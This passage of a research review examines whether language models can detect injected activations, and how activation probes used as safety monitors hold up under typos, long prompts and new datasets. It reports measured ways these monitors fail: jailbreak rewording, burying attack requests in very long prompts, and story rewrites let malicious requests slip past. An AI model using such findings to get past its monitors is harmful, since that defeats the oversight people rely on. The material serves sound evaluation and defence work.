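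The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that an altered run gets a higher detection score than a sham run, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. The largest comparison, with 11,216 pairs from Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, gave an AUROC of 0.5007, and a statistical test indicated that any advantage over chance was below 0.15 percentage points. The smaller comparison, with 508 pairs from all eight models, was also at chance. This is largely because models tended to give the same answer whether or not they had been altered. Qwen said "no change" in almost every run, and in the smaller comparison Mistral reported a change in 94.9% of altered runs and 89.5% of sham runs.

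Ferrara normally drops a pair if either answer is unreadable. Counting unreadable answers as "no change" instead moves the separation $d'$ in the large comparison from +0.004 to −0.122, because alterations cause more unreadable answers than sham runs do. Neither method shows that the model detects alterations, but the statistical bound understates our uncertainty about the effect.

Probes could nevertheless detect the alteration from the activations. Their accuracy on the 48 test runs rose from 95.8% in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral at layer 16 to 100% in both at layers 20 and 24, and it was also 100% at layer 31 of Mistral, its last. Ferrara also fine-tuned Qwen on 400 random directions, each of which replaced the activations of the first three tokens. The fine-tuned model reported every alteration on 100 new directions and gave no false positives in 100 sham runs. The published $d'$ of 5.15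 is the highest value the formula allows with 100 trials of each kind. The test confirms that the procedure can register a correct report. But the alteration always had the same form and location, so the model may have learned a narrow cue, as Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models did.

### Why this null result differs from the positive ones

Model size may be part of the reason, since the positive results with yes/no questions in this section come from Claude and from open models with at least 27 billion parameters. But it cannot be all of it, because Fornasiere and colleagues got high detection rates with few false positives from some models of 8 to 36 billion parameters, using dropout and noise that were no more meaningful than Ferrara's alterations. They changed every layer over a whole sentence and set the strength according to what each model could tolerate, whereas Ferrara mostly worked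 at one layer and, for most models, at one strength. Lindsey's 20% is the best result from a search over layers and strengths, and the average over all settings would look much closer to a null result.

Ferrara also scored the words of the answer, always taking the most likely token. A rise in the probability of "yes" from 1% to 30% would not show up in this data, although Pearson-Vogel and colleagues would have counted it as a large effect. The results for Qwen2.5 7B hint that something similar happened. Its answers always denied a change, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 in sham runs, and this confidence distinguished altered from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. That was the largest of eight estimates, so chance may account for part of it.

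The random perturbations in the same study further complicate the null result. GLM-4 9B reported a change in 6.7% of the altered runs, 4.5% of the sham runs and 38.0% of the runs with a random perturbation. Ferrara interprets such differences as a response to disturbance rather than access to the altered component, which is reasonable for the question the study asks. But by the looser standard of reporting that *something* changed, the model responded to one kind of change and not to another. Alternatively, the perturbation may just have made it more likely to answer "yes". The benchmark included no unrelated yes/no questions under the same perturbation, so the data cannot distinguish these explanations.

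## Separating altered activations from unusual input

Even after ruling out a general drift towards "yes", a model that correctly reports an injection might only be detecting that its state is unusual, and it might respond in the same way to a strange prompt. Most of the experiments described so far can't distinguish these cases. They use the same text in altered and clean runs, so that only the injection can explain a difference between them. But because that text is ordinary, only the altered runs are unusual, and a detector of unusual states scores as well as a detector of interventions.

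A probe trained to separate altered from unaltered activations will use any feature that distinguishes them, including features that any disturbance would produce. Fornasiere and colleagues' likelihood control ruled out the possibility that models find the altered sentence because its words are improbable, but models could still find it because its activations are unusual.

### Two conditions for introspection

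Singh and colleagues argue that a report is introspective in the strong sense only if it meets two conditions. One is privileged access: the right answer must depend on the model's hidden states in a way that an observer could not work out from the input. For an input $t$ with hidden states $h(t)$ and correct answer $y(t)$, they express this through mutual information:

$$I(t;\,y(t)) \text{ is low}, \qquad I(h(t);\,y(t)) \text{ is high}.$$

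If this condition is taken literally, no clean run can meet it. The model computes $h(t)$ from $t$, so its hidden states cannot contain information about the answer that the text lacks. The condition makes more sense for an observer with a limited ability to process the text, such as a linear probe on the input embeddings alone. In an injection experiment, the hidden states also depend on the added vector, so a test that keeps the text fixed satisfies privileged access by design.

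The other condition is that the report comes from a second-order process, a computation about another of the model's own states. Taking hidden states as input is not enough, because every layer of a transformer does that. A model that labels a film review as positive bases the label on its hidden states, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues suggest two signs of a second-order process. It might rely on separate circuits, and it might fail in its own way, so that the answer is correct but the confidence is too high or too low.

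Some researchers doubt that behaviour alone can show whether a model has detected altered activations or only unusual input. Research on human memory has found that people's apparent insight into what they know sometimes rests on shallow cues such as familiarity. Researchers can inspect a language model's computations directly, whereas in people they have to infer the mechanism from behaviour.

### Prompts that push the model towards a concept

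To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues added a third condition, called "gaslight", to Lindsey's experiment. They left the activations unchanged but spent about twenty sentences at the start of the user's message telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept, that nothing else mattered and that it must bring up the concept in every response. In the injection condition, they added a concept vector at every token of the final question. They searched over layers and strengths and reported the setting at which each model detected injections best.

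In one version, the model could answer only that a thought had or had not been injected. The table gives the share of responses that reported an injection.

| Model | Clean run | Injection | Pushing prompt, no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the prompt pushed it towards a concept as when the researchers had injected one. The two models in the main comparison, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, did better at the original task, detecting a substantial share of injections and giving few false positives in clean runs. But they also reported injections when only the prompt had pushed them towards a concept.

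Gemma's 10.9% may understate what it can detect. The best setting in this search was at layer 8, but Macar and colleagues got 39% from the same model with a different prompt and an injection at layer 37. A better injection would still not reduce the false reports under the pushing prompt.

One could also object that the model had no suitable answer. If a message tells it to think constantly about sushi and the only options are "injected thought" and "nothing", the first is an understandable choice. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version with three options and told the model that each would be correct a third of the time. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, with a prompt written as a conversation, were as follows:

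| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Pushing prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, the model named the prompt as the source almost as often as the injection. It was right in 45% of trials on average over the three conditions, compared with 33% for guessing. Its answers contained a little information about the source, since when it reported anything, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after a pushing prompt. That difference is weak evidence, because the results varied by about 15 points between concepts on injected trials and the researchers chose the injection setting for its high score. When they gave the task as an instruction instead of a conversation, the model was near chance and favoured the answer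 "injection".

However, the table does not fit a general detector of unusual input very well either. The model answered "nothing" in 55% of the trials with a pushing prompt, although the manipulation was visible at the top of the message. Such a detector should have found these trials the easiest. The other models' answers in the conversational version are even less informative. Llama 3.1 8B chose "injection" in about 30% of trials in every condition, and Qwen2.5 72B nearly always answered "nothing".

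Singh and colleagues do not treat this as a direct test of introspection. A model could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them, and it could also learn to recognise the signature of an injection without monitoring those states. They expect that training could teach models to distinguish altered activations from unusual input. They conclude only that success with two options does not show that a model's reports track interventions on its activations.

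### Labels that the input already predicts

Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments without tampering, where models predict labels that researchers derive from the models' own activations. Ji-An and colleagues, who introduced this method, choose a direction in the activations, such as the one a logistic regression uses to predict ethical judgements, and project each sentence's activation onto it. They then sort the projections into categories and show the model some sentences with their categories. If the model can predict the category of a new sentence, they take this as evidence that it monitors its own activations.

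A label computed from a model's activations may be just as easy to predict from the input words. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the input embeddings, before any layer had combined information from different words. For one direction, the first principal component of the activations, these probes predicted the labels almost perfectly. The researchers also relabelled the examples so that the meaning of the task no longer helped, and the models' accuracy fell closer to chance. The relabelling may also have made the task harder in other ways, so the fall doesn't prove that the models have no access to their activations.

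In a related experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models prompts that contradicted a known fact, for example by claiming that a Swedish-speaking town speaks Spanish. They measured how strongly the hidden states favoured the stored answer and the prompt's answer, sorted each measure into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. Singh and colleagues compared its predictions with a linear probe that received only the embeddings of the subject and the false answer. These are balanced accuracies:

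| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, stored answer | Llama 3 70B, prompt's answer | Gemma 3 27B, stored answer | Gemma 3 27B, prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 47% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Probe on two embeddings | 49% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The probe did at least as well as the model in every column, without access to any later layer. The probe was trained on 450 examples and the model saw only 30 in its prompt, so the comparison does not show that the probe learns faster. But an observer can predict the labels from the input at least as well as the model does, so the experiment fails the privileged-access condition. Singh and colleagues suggest that the labels may reflect something as simple as how common the names are.

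Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer, which changed the model's predictions in the expected direction, so the representation affects the prediction. But if the model predicts the class from the names themselves, changing its representation of a name would have the same effect.

### Whether noticing an anomaly is enough

Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection can count as introspection. They adopt Lindsey's criteria, under which a model that notices an internal change already has introspective access, provided that its report meets the requirements of grounding and internality and does more than put the change straight into words.

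This definition is reasonable, and it makes part of the dispute a matter of wording. Singh and colleagues can agree that the model detected something internal but deny that it detected an intervention, because unusual text would also have changed its internal state. The difference matters in practice under either definition. Someone who relies on a model to report tampering needs it not to report any when a user merely sends a strange message. Gemma's 48.5% rate of false reports would rule it out for that purpose.

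Zou and colleagues have some evidence that their result does not depend on the words. In one control, they put the concept word itself, such as "volcano", in a candidate position and injected nothing. Localisation accuracy stayed low, which rules out the explanation that the models chose the position based on the word's content. The control is a weaker test of whether models respond to unusual text, because the prompt is a list of ten unrelated words and one more ordinary word does not stand out. A misspelt word or a word in another script at one position would be a better control.

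Tracing the components could help more than further accuracy measurements. Macar and colleagues conclude that their results indicate genuine anomaly detection and are hard to explain by a general push towards answering "yes", but they say it is unclear how to distinguish simulated from genuine introspection. Singh and colleagues welcome the approach but point out that the circuit could still be a first-order anomaly detector. An experiment could narrow this down by testing whether a pushing prompt weakens the same "no"-favouring features as an injection does. If it does, the circuit probably responds to unusual states in general. If only injections weaken those features, the circuit is at least specific to something that injections do and text does not.

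### How probes respond to changes nobody injected

Using a linear probe does not require knowing what the model understands, but the probe can still fail when the text differs from its training data. The best evidence of this comes from probes that flag malicious requests, which predict a different label from injection probes but use the same kind of activations and classifier.

Ordinary typing errors can change activations a great deal. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, replaced single letters with their neighbours on the keyboard and compared activations in three open models. At the affected token, the activation turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length stayed about the same. If an activation of length $R$ turns by an angle $\theta$, it moves a distance of

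$$2R\sin(\theta/2),$$

which is 0.73 to 0.94 times $R$ here. At that token, a typing error is therefore almost as large a change as an injection with a relative strength of 1. The effect faded quickly, to less than 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate malicious from benign requests, using 29 public datasets. The probe read the last layer at the last token of the user's message. They added about three errors per message, such as a wrong letter in the last word, a misplaced capital or a full stop instead of a question mark. Another language model judged that 94.6% of the edited messages they checked kept their original intent.

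| Measure | Clean text | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.9925 |
| Malicious requests found at 5% false positives | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Malicious requests found at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |

The AUROC hardly changes, but at a strict threshold the probe misses almost six times as many malicious requests. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so reporting it alone can hide a failure that matters in use. In the Gaussian model used earlier, AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, so the change in AUROC corresponds to a fall in separation from 4.1 to 3.4 standard deviations. With 1% false positives, this would reduce the share of malicious requests found from 96% to 87%, which is close to the measured figures.

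New datasets reduced probe performance more than typing errors did. David and colleagues trained five kinds of probe with one dataset left out at a time, then tested them on that dataset. On text without typing errors, the probes' AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.92. By the same rough conversion, such probes would find only about 14% to 37% of malicious requests at a 1% false positive rate.

Long prompts can be even harder. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used short prompts to train probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. For one test, they embedded attack requests in very long prompts full of code, and measured false positives on harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

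| Probe | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False positives, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

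The probe that averages over all tokens missed nearly every attack in the long prompts because averaging dilutes the signal from a short request. A request of 100 tokens makes up 10% of a prompt with 1,000 tokens but only about 0.01% of one with 900,000. Using the highest moving average instead finds the attacks, but long harmless prompts then give the probe many more chances to produce a high score by accident.

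Probes can also respond to the subject of a request instead of its purpose. The averaging probe flagged 1.05% of ordinary harmless prompts but 11.4% of harmless questions about security, such as how a well-known data breach happened. Learning a few trigger words could produce this mistake but cannot fully explain it, since Gemini 2.5 Flash itself flagged 14.1% of these harmless questions when asked to classify them. Rewording attacks with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, led to the opposite error, with the averaging probe missing 70.5% of the attacks.

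Other probes generalised much better. The attention probe with short windows missed only 2.4% of the jailbreak prompts and 3.0% of the attacks in long prompts, although its training data included neither. Kramár and colleagues chose it partly for its test results, which makes these figures slightly optimistic, but several similar probes also found at least 94% of the attacks in long prompts. Even the probes that David and colleagues tested on datasets left out of training were well above chance at ranking malicious requests above benign ones. A fitted probe can therefore keep its advantage on new text, though its threshold and false-positive rate may no longer hold. No design was best on every test, and the short-window probe missed 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

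### Whether the signal is lost or has moved

When a frozen probe fails on new text, the activations may no longer contain the signal, or they may contain it in a form the probe does not recognise. Suppose that on the new text, an injection shifts the average activation at the readout by a vector $\delta$, and that $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations there. A frozen probe with weights $w$ and the best possible refitted probe have separations of

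$$d'_{\text{frozen}} = \frac{w^\top \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}, \qquad d'_{\text{refitted}} = \sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}.$$

If the activations vary equally and independently in every direction, the frozen probe's separation equals the refitted probe's separation multiplied by the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\delta$. In the earlier example with $d' = 3.2$, if the direction turned by 80 degrees, the frozen probe's separation would fall to 0.56 and its accuracy to 61%, but a refitted probe could still reach 94.5%.

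A simpler failure occurs when the new text raises or lowers every score by the same amount. The probe still ranks the runs correctly, but its old threshold is in the wrong place. Comparing three scores on the new text separates these cases:

| What the new text changed | Frozen probe, old threshold | Frozen probe, new threshold | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores moved together | Fails | Works | Works |
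| The direction moved | Fails | Fails | Works |
| The linear signal disappeared | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The typing errors do not fit the first row, since a new threshold alone could not restore the probe's performance. David and colleagues tried two other remedies. Also training the probe on text with errors reduced the loss at 1% false positives from 12.0 to 3.7 percentage points. Their second remedy was to copy the model's stored keys and values, add a short fixed text after the user's message in the copy, and place the probe on that text. This left the user's conversation unchanged and reduced the loss to 0.6 points. Most of the information was therefore still available, and attention had carried it past the disturbed tokens.

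Averaging over the last 16 tokens works best when the errors are near the readout. It almost removed the loss from a few errors at the end of a message. When the researchers put an error into every second word, leaving no undisturbed stretch nearby, a loss of 4.5 points remained after averaging.

The attack signal was clearly still present in the long prompts, because an attention probe that also trained on long prompts found nearly all of the attacks. Its direction had probably not moved much either. The linear probe in the second row of Kramár and colleagues' results found 98% of the attacks, although it was trained in the same way as the averaging probe and differed only in how it combined the tokens at test time. A researcher should therefore check how the probe combines tokens before concluding that the model represents the property differently in long texts. Retraining on long prompts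 also took 22 times the resources.

A refitted probe can learn new shortcuts, so it needs its own controls. It can also fail because it has too few examples or because the signal has become nonlinear. Without a refitted probe, however, the second and third rows look the same, which is why the failure of Rubin and colleagues' frozen probes on unnumbered text is hard to interpret.

### A crossed test set

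To separate interventions from unusual input, a researcher needs to run both ordinary and unusual texts, each once with an injection and once without. The invented counts below show how often three detectors would report an injection in 100 runs of each combination.

| Detector responds to | Clean, ordinary text | Altered, ordinary text | Clean, unusual text | Altered, unusual text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
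| Unusual text | 5 | 5 | 85 | 85 |
| Unusual activations | 5 | 90 | 85 | 95 |
| Interventions | 5 | 90 | 7 | 88 |

How good each detector appears depends on which runs the test includes:

| Runs in the test | Unusual text | Unusual activations | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ordinary and altered unusual | 90% | 95% | 91.5% |
| Both kinds of ordinary | 50% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Both kinds of unusual | 50% | 55% | 90.5% |
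| All four | 50% | 73.8% | 91.5% |

If the altered runs also have more unusual text than the clean runs, a detector that ignores the activations scores 90%. Most injection experiments keep the text fixed and ordinary, which reveals that detector's failure but gives the other two detectors the same score. Only the clean runs on unusual text distinguish those two. The researcher should report the false-positive rate for those runs separately, because even the detector of unusual activations scores 73.8% over all four groups, which could be mistaken for moderate success.

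The unusual text must disturb the model enough for the test to be informative. A typing error far from the readout may barely change the activation there. In Llama 3.1 8B, a wrong letter ten tokens before the end of the message turned the activation at the end by only 4.7 degrees, while replacing the final question mark with a slash turned it by 26.4 degrees. Activations from two different prompts typically differed by 34.6 degrees. A researcher can measure how far the injection turns the activation at the readout and choose unusual texts that turn it by a similar angle. For concept vectors, these texts should include prompts that push the model towards the same concept, since their effect resembles the injection's in content as well as size.

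The same crossing works for cues inside the activations. Singh and colleagues suggest testing a supposed detector of interventions on high norms without an intervention and on interventions without a high norm. The second kind is easy to make by rescaling the altered activation to its original length:

$$h'' = \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{h'}{\lVert h' \rVert}$$

In a model that normalises each layer's input by its length, replacing $h'$ with $h''$ leaves the next layer's normalised input unchanged but returns the residual stream to its usual length. If detection then disappears, the detector was relying on length, or on how much a long vector weakens the effect of later layers.

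Some kinds of unusual text should appear only in the test. A probe trained with misspelt clean runs can learn to ignore misspellings and still raise false alarms on foreign-language text or code. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models similarly learned to ignore random vectors. The test also needs enough clean unusual runs. Seven false alarms in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes several hundred such runs, even if none of them produces a false alarm.
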